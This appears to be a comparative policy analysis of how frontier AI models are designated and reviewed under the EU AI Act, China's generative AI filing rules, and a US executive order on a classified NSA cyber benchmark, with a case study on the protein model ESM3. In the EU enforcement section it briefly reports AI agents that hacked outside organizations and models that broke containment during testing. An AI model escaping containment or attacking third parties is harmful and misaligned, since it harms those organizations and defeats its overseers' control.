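The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. In that case the Commission, rather than the provider, has to justify its position. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. The last column below is an assessment of what officials could know before a model reaches the market.

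| | Criterion | Known before release? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Yes |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Yes |
| (c) | Training computation, in FLOP or indicated by estimated cost, time or energy use | Yes |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Yes |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Partly |
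| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No |

The Act does not weight these criteria or specify how many a model must meet, and the only figure it gives for them is 10,000 business users. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", so one strong factor may outweigh several weak ones. Because criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, officials have a reason to look at a specialized model such as ESM3, which generates proteins, even if it used much less computation than the threshold.

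The Act leaves open whether the Commission can designate a model under criterion (f) for its reach alone. Suppose that 20,000 European businesses use a mediocre model. The Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the market, and Recital 111 treats a significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the definition of systemic risk requires a risk specific to such capabilities, which this model lacks. If the Commission designated it for reach alone, the provider would have a good argument against the designation in court. If reach alone can never be enough, however, the word "impact" in Article 51 has very little effect.

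The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a reasoned alert when it has grounds to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel does not have to prove either. After an alert, the Commission "may" designate the model but does not have to.

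When the Commission designates a model, the provider's extra duties begin once the Commission informs it. If a model crosses the compute threshold and the Commission rejects the provider's argument against classification, the duties apply from the date of the crossing. This difference is fair because a company can calculate how much compute it uses but cannot predict how officials will weigh seven criteria.

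### Reassessment and the public list

Once six months have passed since a designation under Annex XIII, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

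This procedure suits a provider whose model the rest of the industry has overtaken. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court instead, because it has no new developments to cite.

Article 52 provides no equivalent procedure for reassessing a model that entered the category through the compute presumption. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have been at the frontier in 2024 and be far behind it by 2028. Because the required level of capability changes over time, its provider could reasonably claim that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities. But the only procedure for arguing this is tied to the notification the provider sent years earlier. Article 52 neither requires the Commission to accept a late request nor forbids it from doing so.

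The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and must keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act sets no date for the first list. The list would help companies that build on these models and let outsiders check whether the Commission treats similar models alike.

### What the Commission can change by itself

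The Commission can change parts of this system through delegated acts, which amend a law without a full legislative procedure. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, blocks it.

Under Article 51, the Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Under Article 52, it can specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. Only new legislation can change the definition of systemic risk, the burden of proof, or the duties that follow from classification.

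Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. But the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. In *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining the compute test in February 2025, before the rules took effect, and that the search for other criteria had begun. The Commission's science service ran a pool of outside experts on classification from September 2024 to June 2025, and the Commission published six reports from it (European Commission, 2025). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

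The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts is much broader than any power California, New York or Illinois gives its officials. It would allow the Commission to use a set of capability tests instead of computation as the main filter, if it could find tests that work. But a delegated act applies to all models, so the Commission could not use one to exempt or single out a particular company.

### The record up to December 2026

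The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Its statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the AI Office's new powers over these models and its tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

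The Commission appointed the 60 members of the new scientific panel in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and no country has more than three nationals among them. According to the European Commission, the panel sends alerts and advises on classification and evaluation methods. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn co-wrote the proposal on identifying high-impact capabilities.

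On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

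The AI Office probably already treats some models as having systemic risk, since the subjects of the safety requests closely match the duties that apply only to such models. It can do this without a designation because the compute presumption applies automatically.

More requests followed in the autumn. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The panel had held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, and it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.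 At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office also briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions, and the members began planning work on evaluations and several types of risk.

Euronews asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines suggest a wider scope, since they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and can require notification before training ends. But a court could give more weight to the exclusion. A company's most capable unreleased model would then fall outside the definition, whatever it did during testing, and a legislature that wanted to license training would first have to remove the exclusion.

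The Commission's accounts of this period do not mention it designating a model under the AI Act, accepting a provider's arguments against the presumption, or receiving a qualified alert. They also do not mention a published list, and the Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. Some of these events may still have happened, because notifications and replies can remain confidential. A list would probably contain some models, given how many Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by mid-2025.

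The EU designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The service had reported enough monthly users in the EU to pass that law's threshold, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The decision concerns the reach of a search service and does not classify any of the models behind it under the AI Act.

Without a published decision under Annex XIII, a company whose model is below the compute threshold can read the seven criteria but has no precedent for how the Commission will weigh high capability in one field against low compute and few users.

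## A biology model below the European threshold

ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, is highly capable in one field but was trained with relatively little compute. Its largest version used about a tenth of the computation at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, an academic paper by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (May 2026), nevertheless proposes that the European Commission designate it. The Commission has announced no decision on ESM3. Designation would add safety duties under the Act but would not require a license.

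### What ESM3 does and who can use it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, shape and function as tokens. During training, its developers hid some of these tokens and the model learned to fill them in. A user can supply some of this information, such as a few amino acids that must sit in certain positions, and ESM3 generates the rest.

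EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, released ESM3 in June 2024. The model's best-known result is a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known natural one. The company estimates that evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce such a difference.

The model comes in three sizes. Hayes (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, gives the training computation for each:

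| Version | Parameters | Training computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² FLOP | Online service |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Online service |

The open version was at first available only to non-commercial users. According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it now has an MIT license, which permits almost any use. Biohub, a non-profit that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started, now hosts the models. It has also recruited the EvolutionaryScale team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026).

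ESM3-open, the smallest version, used about 1/37 of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's guidelines associate with general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to it and conclude that even this version exceeds the guideline figure tenfold. The mistake obscures a problem with their case. The large model used the most computation and has the best capabilities, the medium one produced the fluorescent protein, and the small one has the downloadable weights that worry them.

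### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so before considering ESM3's biological risks, the Commission would have to find that the model has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other products. The last condition is easy to meet, since drug developers can pass ESM3's proposals to other software for screening.

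Recital 98 offers the best argument on the other two. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of the data. ESM3 was trained this way, and all three versions have more than a billion parameters. ESM3 can also predict a protein's shape from its sequence, find a sequence for a given shape, label protein functions and design new proteins, which a biologist would probably call distinct tasks.

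Read literally, however, the recital would also cover a weather model with a billion parameters, whereas the guidelines give weather models as an example of what is not general-purpose. The guidelines also exclude models of "physical systems", and even a model that generates speech if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Only the large version of ESM3 meets the computation part of the guidelines' rough criterion. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set this threshold at 10²², which the medium version would also have exceeded.

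No version of ESM3 meets the language part. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage. Hayes describes an input built from 68,103 keywords taken from written descriptions of proteins, which lets a user ask for a particular type of enzyme. But ESM3 outputs proteins and keywords and cannot write a paragraph.

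This does not rule out designation, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". But Biohub would quote the guidelines in court, and the Commission would have to explain why designing proteins counts as general when forecasting weather does not.

Qureshi and colleagues also point out that Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences, which they take as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That may be right, but the Annex applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose. Even if ESM3 were excluded, the mention of biological sequences would still be relevant to other models, such as a chatbot that can also read and write DNA sequences. The Act doesn't settle whether ESM3 is general-purpose, but the guidelines weigh clearly against treating it as such.

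### Does it match the most advanced models?

If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would next have to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 cannot write software, translate or plan a project, so it would not qualify if a model must match the leaders across the full range of tasks. If one field is enough, the Commission has a reasonable case, at least as of 2024, when EvolutionaryScale believed that no biological model had ever used more computation. The same uncertainty applies to the hypothetical Heron, although Heron is clearly general-purpose.

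The answer also depends on the version. Qureshi and colleagues say that all three have the same core functionality. They do perform the same kinds of task, but they differ in how well they perform them. On one test of predicted shapes, where 1 is a perfect score, Hayes reports 0.78 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 0.85 for the medium model and 0.88 for the large one. ESMFold, an older tool built for this task, scored 0.86.

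The seven criteria in Annex XIII point in different directions:

| Criterion | Evidence on ESM3 | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 to 98.5 billion | Against for ESM3-open, inconclusive for the large version |
| (b) Data | 771 billion tokens, from 2.78 billion natural proteins and synthetic data | Against: large for biology, small beside the data for leading language models |
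| (c) Computation | At most 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Against |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein sequences, shapes and functions | In favor, though the Act sets no performance threshold for them |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Several tasks without extra training, but no autonomy or use of tools | Mixed |
| (f) Business users in the EU | No public figure | Unknown |
| (g) Registered end-users | No public figure | Unknown |

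Biohub's model card shows 2,406 downloads of ESM3-open in a month, but this figure is little help in assessing (f) or (g), because one person can download a model many times and most downloaders may be outside the EU. The Commission could ask Biohub how many accounts its online service has, but it would still not know how many people run their own copies.

The case for designation therefore rests on (d) and part of (e). The Commission could lawfully let one strong factor outweigh the others, but it would need solid evidence that this factor is dangerous.

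### Evidence of added risk

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They find that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponization. They cite a mathematical model in which making several steps easier raises an attacker's chance of success even if every step remains necessary.

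This is a sensible way to organize the question, but the ratings are the paper's own judgments, based on ESM3's documentation. The paper acknowledges that they are subjective and that no measurements support them. It also cites researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

The paper does not compare what an attacker could do with and without ESM3. The fluorescent protein shows that the model can help produce a working protein unlike any known one. It does not show that a novice could do the same, because the developers chose the starting template, filtered tens of thousands of computer-generated candidates and tested fewer than 200 in a laboratory. An expert might gain more from the model, but the paper does not measure how much.

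It also doesn't mention that EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data of ESM3-open, the version the risk assessment relies on. According to Hayes, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences that matched viruses or organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, along with 14 percent of the function keywords.

They then compared ESM3-open with a version trained with the same amount of computation on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a crude method that uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. The score for predicting the shapes of viral proteins fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56.

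The Commission could not dismiss filtering as a mere safeguard, as it does with guardrails, because filtering changes what the model can do, which the Commission has to assess. Hayes does not report how much of the lost ability would return if someone trained the model further. The outside experts the company consulted all agreed that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks. They worked from the company's own risk report, so their view is useful evidence but does not replace an independent test.

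### Designation after release

The Act's duties for systemic-risk models also apply to open-source models. Qureshi and colleagues list restricting access as a typical way to reduce the risk. This is still possible for the larger versions. In *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub says that its online platform already restricts keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins, and that researchers can apply for wider access. It is too late to restrict access to ESM3-open, because people have been able to copy its weights since 2024.

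Newer models further weaken the practical case for designating ESM3. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and can help design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Across five targets related to cancer and immunity, 36 to 88 percent of its compact designs worked in the laboratory. Biohub published the weights under an MIT license after assessing the risks itself. Designating only ESM3 would burden the older model but not its successor, so the decision would matter mainly as a precedent.

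### The case against designation

Qureshi and colleagues say the same gap may apply to other protein models such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion. The most serious objection is that if versatility within one field makes a model general-purpose, developers of models for chemistry, materials and climate would also have to ask whether theirs qualify. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even as a free download, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, whether or not the model poses systemic risk.

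The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. ESM3-open nearly fits that description, but EvolutionaryScale also offered access to industry and planned versions for drug design. A university that works with a pharmaceutical company could also have difficulty qualifying for the exemption.

Designating a small model would also affect people who modify it. Under the guidelines, someone who further trains a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is more than almost any university can afford, but for ESM3-open the threshold is 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would reach that in about 26 days. A laboratory that trained ESM3-open further by that much and released the result could become responsible for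 a model with systemic risk.

Some of that work protects public health. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to detect dangerous COVID variants, and that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Such work depends on understanding mutations in viral proteins, an ability that the developers filtered out of ESM3-open.

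Supporters of designation can reply that Recital 110 expressly mentions lower barriers to weapons development, so it would be strange if the law could not cover the most capable biological models. This is a good reason to change the rules, but a weaker one for stretching the word "general". Qureshi and colleagues would prefer to combine designation with new guidelines, which could include a test for versatility within a specialized field. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII even if it is not general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it would settle the legal problem openly and let legislators decide how to treat research.

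Their remaining suggestion is to add biological models to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Of the four, only this one could lead to a license requirement, because exporters of listed goods need permission. It would do nothing about misuse inside the EU.

### What a Commission decision would have to establish

In a reasoned decision to designate ESM3, the regulator would have to name a version of the model and use evidence about that version throughout. It would have to explain why that version is general-purpose despite the guidelines, clearly enough that developers of weather and chemistry models could tell whether the same reasoning applies to their models. It would also have to identify the most advanced general-purpose models at the time and show, with test results, that ESM3 matches them in a capability relevant to systemic risk.

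The Commission would find it hardest to prove that the risk is specific to that capability. For the large version, it would need tests comparing what users can obtain through the online service with what older tools already provide. For ESM3-open, it would need to test the filtered model, including after further training, and explain what the new duties could still achieve now that anyone can copy the weights. It could request some of this evidence from Biohub, but it would probably have to commission the comparative tests itself.

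## China's approval requirement for public generative AI services

In China, an official would decide whether ESM3 needed clearance by considering whether the service reached the public and could influence opinion or collective action, without having to compare it with the most advanced models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023, require such services to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Although this is formally only a filing, a company usually has to wait until officials accept it before launching, so the regime is closer to licensing than the EU's AI Act or the US state laws are.

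### An undefined criterion

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires an assessment only for public services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". An April 2023 draft had required one for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, according to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

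The criterion already appeared in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017), a set of rules for online news. Under those rules, officials chose the level of assessment for a new technology by its influence on opinion and its capacity for social mobilization. Rules issued in 2018 extended the idea to internet services in general. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), they list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps, and then add any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can incite people to specific activities. A provider must also carry out an assessment if a sharp rise in users greatly increases the service's influence, if unlawful content has spread on it, or if city-level internet regulators or police demand an assessment in writing, which lets officials settle doubtful cases.

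Later rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media repeated the criterion, and the Interim Measures then adopted it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes information control as a central goal of all three.

Xie and Zhao (解 and 赵, 2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that none of the three defines the criterion. They suggest using the 2018 list as a guide and reading it broadly. In their experience, a service may meet the criterion if its audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment, leave messages or publish. The 2025 national standard for these services defines seven terms, including "service provider" and "training data", but not the criterion.

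A chatbot does not fit the 2018 list well, because it answers one person at a time and, unlike a forum, does not let users reach an audience. But a popular chatbot could influence millions of people in the same direction. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that the authorities generally apply the criterion to all public-facing generative AI products, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. In practice, this reverses much of the narrowing between the draft and the final text.

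### How a service gets its filing number

Companies face two procedures with similar names. The older "algorithm filing" is largely a formality. The newer "large model filing" involves direct tests of the model and can delay a launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, learned this from Chinese lawyers in interviews between April and June 2024. The lawyers said the procedures were poorly formalized and changed constantly.

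The Guangzhou government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for filing a large model. The company gets a form from the provincial internet regulator and assesses its own service. It then submits a safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data labeling rules, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without, so officials can see what the model produces by itself.

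The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company revises its documents or model to address the office's comments and resubmits. Once the company passes, the provincial office sends the case to the CAC, which conducts its own document and technical reviews. The CAC then issues a filing number or requires the company to file again. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices only forwarded documents, so the division of work may differ between provinces.

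By law, officials have 30 working days to process the older algorithm filing. Xie and Zhao reported in 2023 that it usually took two to three months because companies often had to supply more material. The Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for the large model filing, which can involve several rounds of further training before officials are satisfied.

An application that directly calls an already filed model needs only a lighter registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals for filings and registrations. The end-of-2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

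| | Large model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | National office | Local office |
| Safety assessment report | Required | Not required |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in ten months, or about 50 a month. An authority can evidently handle far more applications than frontier models would generate, at least when it gives every applicant much the same test. However, one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the thorough procedure to high-risk models. It is also hard to judge from the totals how strict the officials are, because the government publishes only successful filings.

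### What the tests measure

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) calls it a de facto benchmark for compliance. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

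The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer, which matter for sensitive services such as medical information

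For the main test, a company needs at least 2,000 questions. It must include at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks, which concern core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, about three quarters of them on the first 17 risks. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. This pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any separate filter. The test also includes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs and history, among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

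The list of risks does not mention help with weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. An official could put weapons instructions under the catch-all item for content that the law prohibits, but no minimum number of test questions is set for them. The 90 percent pass mark would also be a poor fit for such dangers, because a model could pass with prohibited statements in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers. That rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for workable instructions for making a pathogen.

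If Heron's developer offered the model to the Chinese public, officials would apply the same test to it as to any other chatbot. Heron could get its filing number without anyone examining its unusual skill at finding software flaws.

Companies can prepare for China's test because the standard is public, whereas the US criterion for models with dangerous cyber capabilities is classified. The main uncertainty in China is who has to take the test.

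### Whether the filing is a license

Scholars disagree about how closely the process resembles licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a license before launch. Sheehan, quoted in the same article, concludes that regulators made the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

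The wording of the rules supports Zhang. Article 17 refers companies to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a provider files within ten working days *after* its service starts. The 2018 rules require an assessment report before launch, but the company may carry out the assessment itself, and the rules don't require it to wait for officials to review the report.

Practice supports Sheehan's view. Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants must pass two rounds of official review to get a filing number. Baidu fully opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public in September 2023 after applying for and receiving government approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). Companies that skip the process risk losing their product. A national enforcement campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

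The two accounts are easier to reconcile now that there are two procedures. Zhang's description fits an app that registers its use of a filed model, and Sheehan's fits the large model filing. The large model filing is a license in practice, because a developer has to wait for the officials' decision.

Some Chinese scholars object to blurring filing with licensing in this way. In *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a general study of administrative filings, Wang (王, 2023) argues that a filing should give the state information without prohibiting anything, and criticizes "filing-style licensing". For generative AI, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* proposes that the authorities receive documents and check procedure, while companies formally commit to comply.

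The label affects companies that do not get through. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail", since a company can always adjust its model and try again. But this means a company could spend months revising and resubmitting without ever receiving a final refusal that it could challenge. The Guangzhou guide explains how to resubmit and does not mention an appeal.

### File, or keep the public out

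Many doubtful cases concern the word "public". Xie and Zhao write that selling only to businesses does not automatically exempt a service from the rules. If a business customer uses the model to answer questions from its own customers, officials may well conclude that the public is using it. A trial version may also count once it has enough testers. What Heron's few hundred business customers do with the model would therefore matter more than how many of them there are. Its developer has a good argument against filing if they use it only to check their own software, but a much weaker one if any of them puts it in a public help service.

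A company in this position has good reasons to file anyway. Officials can demand an assessment, and distributors may remove its product before officials do so. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling developers they lacked the required license. The store had little to gain from defending a borderline app. In 2025 Shanghai's regulator had 15 large platforms remove AI products that were unfiled or otherwise non-compliant, according to Mondaq. No public figure shows how many companies filed only to be safe, but the incentives clearly favor doing so.

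Others can avoid the full procedure by limiting what they offer. Bit Wise thinks companies may focus on business customers, or launch abroad while they wait for approval in China. A company can also build on someone else's filed model. According to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, an independently developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed model needs the full filing, while direct use of a filed model needs only registration. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations grew by 120 percent and filings by 66 percent. The difference is consistent with companies choosing the easier route, but it may only reflect that apps are quicker to build than models.

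Some companies do neither. Li (李, 2025), another Han Kun lawyer, observes in *企业使用者视角下* that many businesses find the overlapping rules confusing and have adopted a wait-and-see attitude to generative AI. A vague criterion therefore also holds back some services that are never submitted for review.

### Powerful models outside the criterion

The criterion concerns influence on the public, so a model's size and capability do not determine whether its provider must file. The CAC's latest notice includes three services that run on mobile phones, where models have to be small. Article 2 exempts research and use that do not involve a service to the public, so a company could train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without filing. The compute thresholds in the US states and the EU have almost the opposite effect.

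*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes pre-deployment assessment and continuous monitoring as a foundation that China could extend to more severe risks. Officials already have early access to models and a way to delay their release. They would need new tests for dangerous capabilities and a different criterion for deciding which models to review, so that a powerful model was not exempt merely because few people could use it.

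A revision of the Cybersecurity Law adopted in October 2025 directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, but it creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 would require an additional expert review for research on certain systems, including those that make highly autonomous decisions and those that guide public opinion. This review could take place before a product exists, whereas the filing cannot. In 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued opinions on AI agents, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports plans for a mandatory security standard for agent applications.

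None of this has replaced the test of influence on the public, and the CAC repeated the 2023 wording in its November 2026 notice. A wider change would probably need a dedicated AI law. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes licenses for high-risk AI activities, but it is an academic text. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but published no official draft, and in July 2026 China's planning agency called for faster progress, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

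## The NSA's classified test for covered frontier models

Unlike China's public chatbot test, the US government's test for AI models is secret and focuses on cyber capabilities. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The designation doesn't require the developer to get a license, and the developer may legally ignore the accompanying review. But OpenAI has already waited for the government's approval before releasing a model to the public.

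### What the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls War) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and it includes the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, makes that determination. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but none of them has a veto.

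The NSA Director clearly determines the *threshold*, since the preceding sentence refers to that decision, but the order does not state plainly who makes the final decision when it is doubtful whether a model qualifies. It only lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the Director both decisions, which is the more natural reading because the NSA would have the test results.

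Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and government choose together. The 30 days therefore come before the first outside release, which may be well before the public launch. They apply only to models that are already covered, and the order sets no time limit for the testing officials must first do to determine that.

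An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the reduction a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. But the disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models.

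### Voluntary review, involuntary designation

A developer can refuse to take part in the review, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. But the NSA can assess or designate a model without the developer's consent. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. Before release, it usually needs the developer's help, so a developer that refuses can delay designation until the model is available and it is too late for an early review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of such gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

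Designation formally changes little for a developer that stays out, which doesn't have to hand over the model or postpone its release. It still has some effect, because section 2 of the order directs CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate. Designation would presumably also attract the attention of officials with stronger powers.

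The order leaves out most of the procedure that the EU's AI Act provides for its own category:

| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | 10²⁵ FLOP, "high-impact capabilities" and the seven criteria of Annex XIII |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None for a provider's arguments |
| Written reasons | Not required | Required |
| Hearing | Not required | Required before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments |
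| Appeal | None | EU courts, and reassessment of some designations after six months |
| Public list of designated models | Not required | Required |

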